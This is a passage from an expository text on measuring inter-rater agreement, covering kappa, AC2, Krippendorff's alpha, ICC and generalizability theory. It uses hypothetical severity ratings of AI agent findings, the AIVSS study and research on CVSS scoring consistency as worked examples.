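Here i and j are the positions of the two ratings on a scale of K levels. On a four-level scale, assessors get full credit for an exact match, 8/9 for ratings one level apart, 5/9 for two and nothing for three. Po becomes the average credit they earned, and Pe the average credit they would earn by chance, calculated from each assessor's rating habits as before. Alpha can use the squared distance between levels in the same way.

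Gwet's AC2 applies these credits to AC1. Its chance term is:

Pe = T / [K × (K − 1)] × [sum over all levels of π × (1 − π)]

T is the total credit over all K × K combinations of levels. For numerical scores, such as CVSS scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between findings.

To see the effect of partial credit, suppose Marta and Joel had rated their 100 findings on four levels. They still agree that 2 findings are critical, and they agree on another 90: 20 high, 40 medium and 30 low. On each of the remaining eight, one assessor says critical. The other says high every time in the first version of this example, and low every time in the second.

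| | Critical against high | Critical against low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| AC2 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Only the weighted statistics distinguish small disagreements from large ones. The unweighted kappa was 0.29 with two categories and is 0.88 for the whole scale, although Marta and Joel each rated six findings critical and still agree on only two of them. It rose only because it now also measures how consistently they distinguish low, medium and high findings. Kappa for a whole scale can therefore be high even when assessors hardly agree on the top level.

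Quadratic credit also assumes that being one level apart matters little. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters disagreed most about access and deployment, always by one level, between levels 2 and 3. Weighted kappa and AC2 were both 0.912, and the paper describes the disagreements as minor differences in calibration. On a severity scale, a bounty or a release hold might begin at that boundary, as with Microsoft's Important and Moderate levels, so each of these disagreements would change what happens to the finding.

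### The AIVSS reproducibility study

Aviv and colleagues used these statistics to test whether other people would reproduce their AIVSS severity levels for threats to AI shopping agents. One rater had assigned the original levels. Eight others, from universities and industry, then rated threats independently using the same rubric, after two practice examples that didn't count.

The test used 25 of the 48 threats, including some close to the threshold for High. All eight raters assessed five of these threats. The researchers divided the other 20 into two batches of ten, each rated by four people, which made 120 ratings in all. For each threat, raters answered the 11 questions behind a CVSS 4.0 base score and scored the ten agent factors. The researchers then used the AIVSS formula, which averages the base score and the agent factor score, to calculate severity instead of asking raters to choose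 a level.

| Statistic | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |

The raters also matched the original level in 111 of the 120 ratings, or 92.5%.

These results are good, but the AC2 overstates them. Aviv and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 threats fell in each level, but the spread was probably narrow, since only eight of all 48 threats reached High and the formula makes Critical very hard to reach. If every rating was Medium or High, and 26% were High, exact agreement of 92.3% would give an alpha of about 0.80 and, on a four-level scale, an AC2 of about 0.99. Both are close to the published figures, though other mixtures might fit too.

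In that reconstruction, raters who assigned Medium and High at random in the same proportions would agree exactly only 62% of the time, yet their AC2 would be about 0.93. A disagreement between neighboring levels loses only a ninth of the credit because the scale includes levels that nobody used. Most of the 0.984 could therefore come from the narrow spread of ratings. Alpha doesn't have this problem, since adding unused levels shrinks the observed and expected disagreement by the same proportion. An alpha of 0.802 and exact agreement well above 62% suggest that the raters were distinguishing between threats. But the interval for alpha is wide because it is based on 25 threats and few disagreements, and a value at its lower end would be a poor result.

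The wide severity levels also raise agreement. If one rater's answers put a threat at 5.5, another could score five of the ten factors half a point higher and reach 6.7, which is still Medium. The study measures agreement on the final levels, so it doesn't show how often the raters gave the same answers.

They also had less to disagree about than Marta and Joel, because the questionnaire specified which deployment to assume for each threat. Marta and Joel had to guess whether the retailer's agent could reach saved payment cards.

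### Where "slight" and "substantial" come from

Before collecting ratings, Aviv and colleagues set a target: the lower end of the interval for AC2 should be at least 0.61. They took that number from a table in Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, which attaches a word to each range of kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
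| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch used the table to discuss the results of one medical example in consistent terms. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each classified the same patients' records into four levels, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. Landis and Koch called the table's divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose.

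Their own data help show that the same label can cover very different rates of agreement. The neurologists agreed on 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients, or 48%, which gives a kappa of 0.30 and counts as "fair". Marta and Joel agreed on 92% of their findings, but their kappa is 0.29, which also counts as "fair".

The labels are even more misleading when applied to other statistics. Marta and Joel's AC1 of 0.91 would make their agreement "almost perfect". Kim and colleagues label both statistics, and in one row they call the scientists' agreement about human-written criticisms both "slight" and "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the labels to AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that 0.61 isn't a validated cutoff for AC2. If the reconstruction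 of their ratings is roughly right, raters assigning levels at random could have passed it.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page, explains that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language data, James (2026) describes a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with benchmarks based on repeating the rating exercise. James also recommends publishing confidence intervals. The interval for the alpha in the AIVSS study considerably changes how that alpha should be interpreted.

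Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter, requiring an alpha of at least 0.800 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, builds on these for AI evaluation, proposing at least 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where scores are used to decide whether to deploy a model. The AIVSS study's alpha just passes the highest of these thresholds, but the lower end of its interval is below all of them. These cutoffs are conventions too, and alpha, like kappa, falls when serious findings are rare, so a team could miss the 0.80 threshold partly because it had few serious findings that month.

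### How often AI evaluations report agreement

Many studies report no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published or posted between 2022 and 2026, and counted 26 without one. Caban listed separately another five that reported only percent agreement. One of these five had contractors rank language model outputs and reported that the contractors agreed 72% to 77% of the time.

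The count doesn't show how common the omission is across the field, because Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Not every omission is a fault. Five of the 55 papers included no rating study, and several others used a fixed rule to score agents, such as whether the agent's code passed a set of tests. With a fixed rule, there are no raters to compare, though the scores can still be consistently wrong.

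Caban also checked the reliability of the review by having three language models classify the same papers. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which agreement statistic each paper used, if any. They agreed much less about whether a paper had used a suitable statistic and reported it properly, with an alpha of 0.549. Caban's estimate that about 80% of the papers failed this broader test is therefore much less reliable than the count of 26. The four raters' individual figures ranged from 61% to 84%.

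## How disagreement is traced to assessors, findings and occasions

Caban's four raters agreed poorly about whether papers had used a suitable agreement statistic (alpha of 0.549), and some raters were plainly stricter than others. Training them to a common standard might fix the differences in strictness, but it would help less with papers that were hard to classify or with a rater who would answer differently next week. Any mixture of these problems could have produced the alpha, so it doesn't show which one to work on.

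To find out, researchers split the variation in a set of ratings into variance components, each with a different source.

### Fifteen ratings, split by hand

Suppose the retailer adds a third assessor, Ruth, who used to work in product safety. She, Marta and Joel each score five findings about the customer-service agent from 0 to 10, without conferring:

| Finding | Marta | Joel | Ruth | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
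| Agent reveals its hidden instructions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent promises a refund that nobody is owed | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent recommends an unsafe use of a product | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent emails a customer's data to a stranger | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent resets a customer's password for a stranger | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the usual model, each score is the sum of four parts. Marta's 6 for the refund is the overall mean of 5, minus 1 because the refund is less serious than the average finding, plus 1 because Marta scores a point above average overall, plus a remainder of 1. The remainder may reflect her years in payment fraud, or it may be a slip, and nobody can tell which from only one score per rater per finding.

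The calculation starts with a mean square for each source of variation:

- The findings' means differ from the overall mean by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. The squares add up to 20. Multiplying by the three raters and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of findings) gives 15.
- The raters' means differ from the overall mean by 1, −1 and 0. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the five findings and dividing by 2 gives 5.
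- Six of the fifteen remainders are 1 or −1, and the others are 0. The squares add up to 6. Dividing by 8, which is 4 × 2, gives 0.75.

The first two mean squares also contain some of the remainder, because a slip changes the averages too. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, give the expected size of each one, from which the variance components follow:

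| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findings (F) | 15 | (15 − 0.75) / 3 = 4.75 | 75% |
| Raters' overall strictness (R) | 5 | (5 − 0.75) / 5 = 0.85 | 13% |
| Finding-by-rater remainder (E) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 12% |

Three quarters of the variation comes from differences between the findings, which is what the retailer wants. Slightly more than half of the rest comes from differences in strictness, with Marta scoring consistently high and Joel consistently low. A calibration session could reduce that part, but it might not help with the remainder, where the assessors disagree about particular findings.

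Five findings and three raters illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a real study. Mondal and colleagues calculated how many subjects a study needs for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.2 when true reliability is 0.7. With five raters, about 53 subjects are enough if the variance from strictness is a tenth of the remainder. If the variance from strictness is twice the remainder, the interval stays wider than 0.4 however many subjects are assessed, because five raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ in strictness.

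### Ranking findings and setting levels

The intraclass correlation (ICC), the findings' share of the variation, has two common versions, depending on whether strictness counts as error:

consistency ICC = F / (F + E)

agreement ICC = F / (F + R + E)

Here they are 4.75/5.50 = 0.86 and 4.75/6.35 = 0.75. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when they differ, because a gap is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others.

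Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the same approach to averages of several ratings and to further sources of variation. For the average of k raters, its two main coefficients are:

generalizability coefficient = F / (F + E/k)

dependability coefficient = F / (F + (R + E)/k)

With one rater they equal the two ICCs. With three they rise to 0.95 and 0.90.

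The generalizability coefficient suits decisions that depend only on the order of the findings. If Marta scores all five and the retailer fixes the worst first, her extra point doesn't matter, because she adds it to every finding and the order stays the same. Now suppose the retailer holds a release for any finding that scores 7 or more. Marta would hold it for the password reset and the data leak, but Joel would hold it only for the password reset. The dependability coefficient suits a release threshold like this one, because an assessor's strictness affects the outcome.

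The two coefficients can be much further apart than this. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) had three untrained online workers rate how imaginative people's answers were to prompts such as what would happen if humans no longer needed sleep. On these prompts, differences in the raters' overall strictness accounted for 56.9% of the variation, and their differing views of particular people for only 2.5%. Whether someone reached a fixed pass mark would have depended heavily on who rated them, even though the raters hardly differed in whom they favored.

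When a decision depends on a threshold, expressing the error in points also helps. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, note that some researchers find this more informative than a coefficient. The standard error of one rater's score here is √(0.85 + 0.75), or about 1.3 points. For the average of three raters, it is about 0.7. A score of 6.5 from one rater is therefore well within one standard error of a threshold at 7.

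Another advantage of points is that, unlike an ICC, they don't depend directly on how varied the findings are. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, asked diabetes specialists to rate the quality of answers to patients' questions, half of them written by a chatbot and half by clinicians. The single-rater ICC was 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians', but 0.272 for all the answers together. The raters were no more consistent in the pooled set, but its ICC was higher because the chatbot's answers scored about 0.8 points higher on average, and that gap counted as variation between answers.

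A generalizability coefficient can also be low because the things being rated are nearly alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.60 on a safety measure and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum. More rater training would be the wrong response to a coefficient that is low for this reason.

### How much averaging helps

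The effect of averaging follows from the same formulas. Set the total variance of a single rating to 1. A share ρ comes from real differences between findings, and the other 1 − ρ is error. Averaging k raters leaves the first part alone, since they all rate the same findings. It divides the second by k, because one rater's error upward tends to offset another's downward. So:

reliability of the average = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

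This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability T:

k = T(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − T)]

The number of raters needed to reach a reliability of 0.80 depends heavily on the reliability of a single rater. If that is 0.75, two raters are enough. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-rater reliability of 0.186 for psychiatrists rating the severity of potential harm in AI responses. At that level, three raters together have a reliability of 0.41, five have 0.53 and ten have 0.70. Reaching 0.80 would take 18 raters (0.80 × 0.814 / (0.186 × 0.20) = 17.5, rounded up). For clinical accuracy, where Guo and colleagues found a single-rater ICC of 0.087, it would take about 42.

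Both studies also report the reliability of a three-rater average. These figures have to match the formula's because researchers calculate both from the same variance components, so the match doesn't confirm that averaging works as well as predicted. To test that, researchers would need to have separate panels of three rate the same findings and compare the panels' averages.

### When raters share an error

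Averaging removes errors only if assessors make them independently. Suppose the agent can open saved payment cards and none of the three assessors knows it. They would all underrate the findings where card access matters, and the calculation above would include their shared error in F, as if it were a real difference between findings.

Suppose that 1.75 of the 4.75 in F comes from shared errors like this one, unrelated to how serious the findings really are. The dependability coefficient would be the same as before, but much less of the variation in the scores would reflect real seriousness:

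| Raters averaged | Dependability coefficient | Share of variation reflecting real seriousness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The last column can't exceed 3.00/4.75 = 0.63, however many similar raters the retailer adds. The dependability coefficient approaches 1 as raters are added, so it keeps rising even when the panel's ratings hardly improve.

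The shared error may also come from the material everyone rates. Caban gives the example of tests in which a model plays the customer. If the simulated customers don't behave like real ones, raters can agree perfectly about the transcripts and still be wrong about how the system will perform.

Raters who confer before scoring cause a similar problem. If Joel persuades the other two that the refund is trivial, the three scores are closer to one opinion than to three. A formula that treats them as independent will then overstate the reliability of their average.

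### Occasions, wording, rubrics and organizations

In generalizability theory, a facet is any source of variation that a study examines other than the findings themselves, such as the rater or the occasion. To examine both, the retailer could have Marta, Joel and Ruth score the same five findings in March and again in September, from unchanged reports.

Scoring twice can separate raters' settled views from noise. If Marta puts the refund a point too high in both months, she probably takes refunds more seriously than the others do, but if she does so only once, it was probably a slip. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks scored by language models, ran every combination three times because a study can't measure its own noise from a single run.

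The two-occasion design gives six components of error, and they call for different responses:

| Component | What it looks like | What might reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater | Marta scores everything higher than Joel | Calibration, or adjusting for strictness |
| Finding by rater | Marta is high on fraud, Ruth on product safety | Clearer criteria for those types of finding, more raters |
| Occasion | Everyone scores higher in the month after a scandal | Comparing new findings with a fixed set of old ones |
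| Finding by occasion | Data leaks alone look worse to everyone after a publicized leak | Rating again later |
| Rater by occasion | Joel becomes stricter over the year and Ruth doesn't | Repeating the calibration |
| Remainder | Slips, misreadings and anything the study didn't record | Clearer reports, more ratings |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models used as judges. The remedy for a judge whose average is far from the others' is to recalibrate or remove it, whereas someone should review the particular items on which judges split.

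The wording of a report can also be a facet. The retailer could write up each finding twice, once in alarming terms and once in mild ones, and assign the versions at random. Each assessor should see only one version of a finding at a time, since anyone who saw both together would notice that only the wording differed.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish random facets, whose conditions stand for a larger set, from fixed ones, where only the conditions in the study matter. Raters are normally a random facet, because the retailer cares about whoever is on duty next month as well as these three. Rubric version is a fixed facet if the retailer is choosing between its old rubric and a new one, because only those two versions matter. The useful result is then the reliability under each version.

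The effect of an assessor's organization is harder to study because most assessors work for only one. To separate differences between colleagues from differences between employers, a study needs several assessors from each of several organizations, all rating the same findings. Averaging the ratings of ten assessors from one company evens out their personal quirks but not any view the company has taught them all, such as a view on whether exposing an address counts as harm.

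### More raters or more occasions

Researchers call the analysis that estimates the components a G study (for generalizability). A D study (for decision) then uses them to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. For an average over several raters and occasions, with every rater scoring on every occasion, the error in an absolute level is:

error = (rater + finding by rater) / number of raters + (occasion + finding by occasion) / number of occasions + (rater by occasion + remainder) / (raters × occasions)

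Suppose the retailer can collect six ratings per finding. The last term is the same however it divides them between raters and occasions, so the choice depends on the first two terms. The table shows the dependability coefficient for two invented sets of results. In both sets, the findings' variance is 4.75 and the last two components total 0.6. In the first set, the two rater components total 1.2 and the two occasion components total 0.12. In the second, they total 0.4 and 0.9.

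| Design | Raters vary more | Occasions vary more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 raters, one occasion | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 3 raters, two occasions | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 2 raters, three occasions | 0.87 | 0.89 |

An audit that lasts several weeks could wait for a second rating occasion, but an incident team that has to act within hours can't, even if one is recommended in the table.

### Uses in AI safety so far

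Few studies have applied generalizability theory to AI safety, and those from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure models or benchmark averages. No published study has yet measured how much of the variation in severity ratings of individual safety findings comes from the findings, the human assessors and the occasions. More research on AI raters comes from education. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, compares human and AI scoring of a Chinese language exam.

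Messing's study is the closest to severity rating. It used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three language models judged whether 141 answers from four other models were safe, under varied prompt wordings and settings and with repeated runs. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated overall safety rate, and judges' disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt, taken alone, accounted for less than 0.5%.

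Adding test items does not reduce the largest of these sources of error, because a lenient judge is lenient on the new items too. According to Messing's D study, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

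These percentages describe a benchmark average and don't apply to single ratings. Random variation between repeated runs was large for individual items but nearly disappeared from the average. A team rating one jailbreak has no average to rely on, so repeat ratings could matter much more than they did for Messing.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured models rather than findings. It tested whether a single combined safety score would reliably separate five models across four safety benchmarks and four ways of deploying a model, such as calling it directly or splitting a task among several copies. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, mainly because models that did well on one benchmark did badly on another. With twelve benchmarks and eight deployment types, the coefficient is projected to rise to 0.51.

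With only five models, however, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which covers almost everything from useless to very good. Gringras reasonably concludes that the data don't support basing a release decision on one combined score, though the data don't show that such a score is unreliable either. Raters weren't a facet in the analysis, so it doesn't show how much the scores depend on who or what assigned them.

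### Adjusting for each rater's strictness

A variance component measures how much raters differ in strictness overall, which isn't enough to adjust a particular rater's score. Many-facet Rasch models estimate each rater's strictness and adjust scores for it.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used one to place 50,070 social media comments on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They recruited 11,143 online workers, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting or how violent it was. The model for each answer is:

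log(probability of label k / probability of label k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for any comment to score high on that question, and τ is how hard it is to move from label k − 1 to label k. α is how reluctant the annotator is to choose higher labels. (Rasch researchers call α the rater's "severity", which has nothing to do with the severity of a finding.) Suppose θ is 1 and δ and τ are 0. If an annotator with an α of −1 is choosing between the two labels, the log odds are 2, which means an 88% chance of picking the higher one. For an annotator with an α of 1, the log odds are 0 and the chance is 50%. The model can therefore treat their different answers as evidence of the same θ.

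Estimating α requires assessors to rate some of the same findings. If Joel sees only trivial findings, his low scores could come from his leniency or from the findings themselves. Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a common reference set that covered the whole scale. Four annotators reviewed each ordinary comment, so chains of shared comments linked everyone in the study. The retailer could do something similar by mixing a few old findings into each assessor's queue.

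The comment scores and the estimates of annotators' strictness each had a reliability of 94%. The second figure means that the study could tell strict annotators from lenient ones, not that the annotators agreed. Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators don't need to agree, because consistent leniency is easy to correct for. Erratic rating is harder to correct for, and they removed workers whose answers looked unreliable.

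Rasch models also use the data to estimate the size of each step between severity levels, through the τ values. To calculate an ICC, researchers instead have to turn low, medium, high and critical into numbers, usually 1 to 4, as if the steps were equal.

The adjustment compares each rater with the others, so it can't correct a leniency that they all share. It also doesn't settle disagreements about particular findings. A rough version for the five findings above would subtract a point from each of Marta's scores and add one to each of Joel's. Their scores for the refund would then be 5 and 3 instead of 6 and 2. But for the data leak, Marta's 7 and Joel's 6 would become 6 and 7. They would still be one point apart, and Joel's score would now be the one at the release threshold.

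## What studies of software vulnerability scoring found

Studies of CVSS are the best available evidence of how consistently people use a mature severity scale. Software security teams have scored flaws with CVSS since 2005. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains it, publishes definitions, a user guide, 29 worked examples and training courses. Under the version 3.1 specification, scoring should be "agnostic to the individual and their organization", and several groups of researchers have tested whether it is.

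### How 196 practitioners scored eight flaws

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) recruited 196 people who had used CVSS at work for about six years on average. The researchers randomly split the participants into groups of 97 and 99, and each group scored four flaws with CVSS 3.1 from short descriptions. The flaws were of common types that experienced scorers argue about.

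Two of the flaws are cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The reflected kind requires the victim to click a crafted link, while in the stored kind the code sits on the site and runs for anyone who opens the page. The published levels below come from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) or FIRST's examples.

| Flaw | Published level | None or Low | Medium | High | Critical | Chance that two participants agree |
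| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | Medium | 6 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Medium | 4 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| Database commands slipped into a web form | High | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its software version | Medium | 15 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat runs code hidden in a PDF | High | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
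| Google Chrome runs code hidden in an image | High | 5 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking app doesn't verify the server's identity | High | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Login cookie lacks a protective setting | Medium | 25 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the counts in *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the study's data file, with None and Low treated as separate levels. On average, two randomly chosen participants gave a flaw the same level 41% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is about 0.16, far below the 0.667 minimum Krippendorff sets for tentative conclusions. Alpha is low partly because all eight published levels are Medium or High, which leaves little real variation for raters to detect. But the narrow range doesn't explain the 41% agreement, and 45% of the ratings differed from the published level.

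Assessors probably agree more at work than they did in this study. The participants worked alone from a few sentences. At work, assessors normally know more about the software, and 107 of the participants said that other people always or often review their scores.

The choice of contentious flaws doesn't seem to explain all the disagreement either. According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi (2015) surveyed 384 people who each scored ten flaws, seven of them picked at random from the national database, using CVSS 2, an older version of the scoring system. In 38% of the evaluations, the severity differed from the database's.

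### The questions that divided them

One contested question was the attack vector, or where the attacker has to be. For the Chrome flaw, 70 participants answered "network" and 29 answered "local". For the Acrobat flaw, 59 answered "local" and 39 answered "network". Either answer sounds reasonable because, in both cases, a malicious file arrives over the internet and then exploits a program on the victim's computer. FIRST's guidance is "network" for Chrome and "local" for Acrobat, but the reasoning is spread over two documents.

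On the advice of Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, the researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (observed variance / variance if raters chose every answer equally often)

The coefficient was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat, which they call poor. It was 0.75 for the banking app, although the majority was no larger than for Chrome: 66 participants said "network", 29 "adjacent network" and 4 "local". The coefficient is higher because "adjacent network" is only one step from "network" on the scale, while "local" is two. As with AC2, the result depends on answers that hardly anyone gave, so the raw splits are easier to interpret.

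Participants were least consistent on Scope, the metric for whether an attack can cross a security boundary. Finn's coefficient was below 0.1 for all five flaws where the researchers examined it, and one participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets "10 coin tosses". Between 61% and 65% of participants chose "unchanged" for each flaw, whether the published answer was "changed" (the two cross-site scripting flaws) or "unchanged" (the other three), so their answers contained almost no information about the flaw.

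Not all of these disagreements change the severity level. With the published answers, the Chrome flaw scores 8.8, which is High. Changing the attack vector to "local" lowers the score to 7.8, which is still High. Changing Scope instead raises it to 9.6, which is Critical.

When scoring user interaction, 73 of 97 participants answered "required" for reflected cross-site scripting, but only 57 did for stored cross-site scripting. According to FIRST's examples, the answer is "required" for both, because the victim at least has to visit the page. Many participants evidently didn't count an ordinary visit as interaction. Marta and Joel disagree about the clerk's click for much the same reason.

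### The same people nine months later

Wunder and colleagues invited participants back after nine months, and 59 took part. Each rescored two flaws from the first survey, mixed in with two new ones. The paper's headline figure, 68%, is the share of participants who changed the severity level of at least one of their two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

| Flaw | Same level | Lower | Higher |
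| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Login cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the changes, 24 were downward and 27 were upward, so the group hadn't become stricter or more lenient. The descriptions were unchanged, and a CVSS base score isn't supposed to vary over time, so most of the changes are probably noise.

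Participants in the follow-up gave a flaw the same severity level as before 57% of the time. For the same four flaws, two different participants in the main survey would have agreed about 42% of the time. An organization that sent every report to the same person would therefore still see much of the inconsistency. The follow-up participants were volunteers and rated only two old flaws each, so the exact gap between the two rates is uncertain.

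### Experience, training and the wording of the questions

Wunder and colleagues conclude that inconsistency has more to do with CVSS than with the people using it. They counted how many of each participant's answers to contested questions matched FIRST's documents, then looked for personal factors that predicted the count. Years of using CVSS, training courses and self-rated knowledge of the documents did not predict it. People who consulted the documents while scoring had more matching answers. The strongest predictor was the number of correct answers to seven test questions about the documents. All the factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in the count.

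That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each participant's count covered only five answers, and people's ratings are unstable, so much of the variation between counts must be chance, which no personal factor could predict. The comparison of the two cross-site scripting flaws is more persuasive because the same 97 people answered the same question about the same software, and they agreed less when the flaw was a more borderline case of "interaction".

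About 30% of participants had never consulted the specification or the user guide for version 3.1, where FIRST draws these lines. On one test question, 121 of 196 said they judge impact by a realistic scenario, while 65 chose the reasonable worst case, which is what FIRST instructs assessors to use. This difference alone could separate two assessors by a level, and it also divides Marta and Joel.

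In the survey, 169 users agreed that CVSS scores differ depending on who calculates them. This seems to be the basis for the paper's statement that 85% find CVSS inconsistent. Only 97 agreed that it is too inconsistent, but 157 found it helpful for assessing flaws.

Another experiment gives more weight to knowledge. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, recruited 35 computing students with no security training, 19 security students, and 19 professionals with a median of six years in security. None had scored flaws with CVSS 3 before. After a short seminar, they had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the experts who maintain CVSS. The experiment left out Scope. An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018),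 gives these error rates for the two questions that have only two possible answers:

| Question | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack complexity | 47% | 35% | 35% |
| User interaction | 45% | 45% | 28% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Security knowledge clearly helped, but the professionals did better than the security students only on user interaction. Most mistakes on the other questions were off by one step. Overall scores were close to the experts' on average, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

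Among the professionals, each extra year of experience reduced errors on user interaction and privileges by roughly 20%, and knowledge of attacks reduced errors on attack vector and complexity by almost 60%. These figures, which come from the 13 professionals who completed a questionnaire, conflict with the later survey's finding that experience makes no difference. However, they concern years in security among people new to CVSS 3, while the later survey measured years of using CVSS among people who all used it already. People with more experience may understand a flaw better without knowing where FIRST draws its boundaries.

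### When organizations score the same flaw

Several hundred organizations, many of them software vendors, can register new flaws and give them CVSS scores. For years the NVD often added its own, so thousands of flaws have two scores.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared these pairs up to January 2025. Of 43,997 flaws with two CVSS 3.1 scores, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. How often an organization disagreed with the NVD varied widely. Oracle and the NVD differed on at most 2 of 335 flaws for any single question, while the vulnerability database VulDB and the NVD differed on confidentiality for 82% of 4,742 flaws. When scores conflicted, vendors tended to score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, and security researchers about 1.1 points lower.

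Pairs of scores aren't always independent. The odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the other organization published before the NVD as when the NVD published first, although the effect was weaker for vendors. Some organizations may copy a score the NVD has already published, in which case the real disagreement is larger than measured.

Some organizations also score identically described flaws differently. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws in which the description, type of weakness and affected product all matched. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 of the groups, and the NVD's within 62. Cisco's differed in only 4 of 41 groups. *The Flaw Within* (2023), an earlier study of the NVD's entries, identified 12,866 with inconsistent scores. Some differences may be justified, because companies fill in templates and different flaws can end up with identical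 text. But people who have only the text can't tell which differences are justified.

Two organizations can score the same flaw differently and both be right, because they may be assessing different things. *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* (Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ghost, a flaw in a widely used software library. The NVD scored it 10, assuming the worst case, while Siemens scored it 5.5 for one of its industrial network products, which doesn't call the vulnerable function itself.

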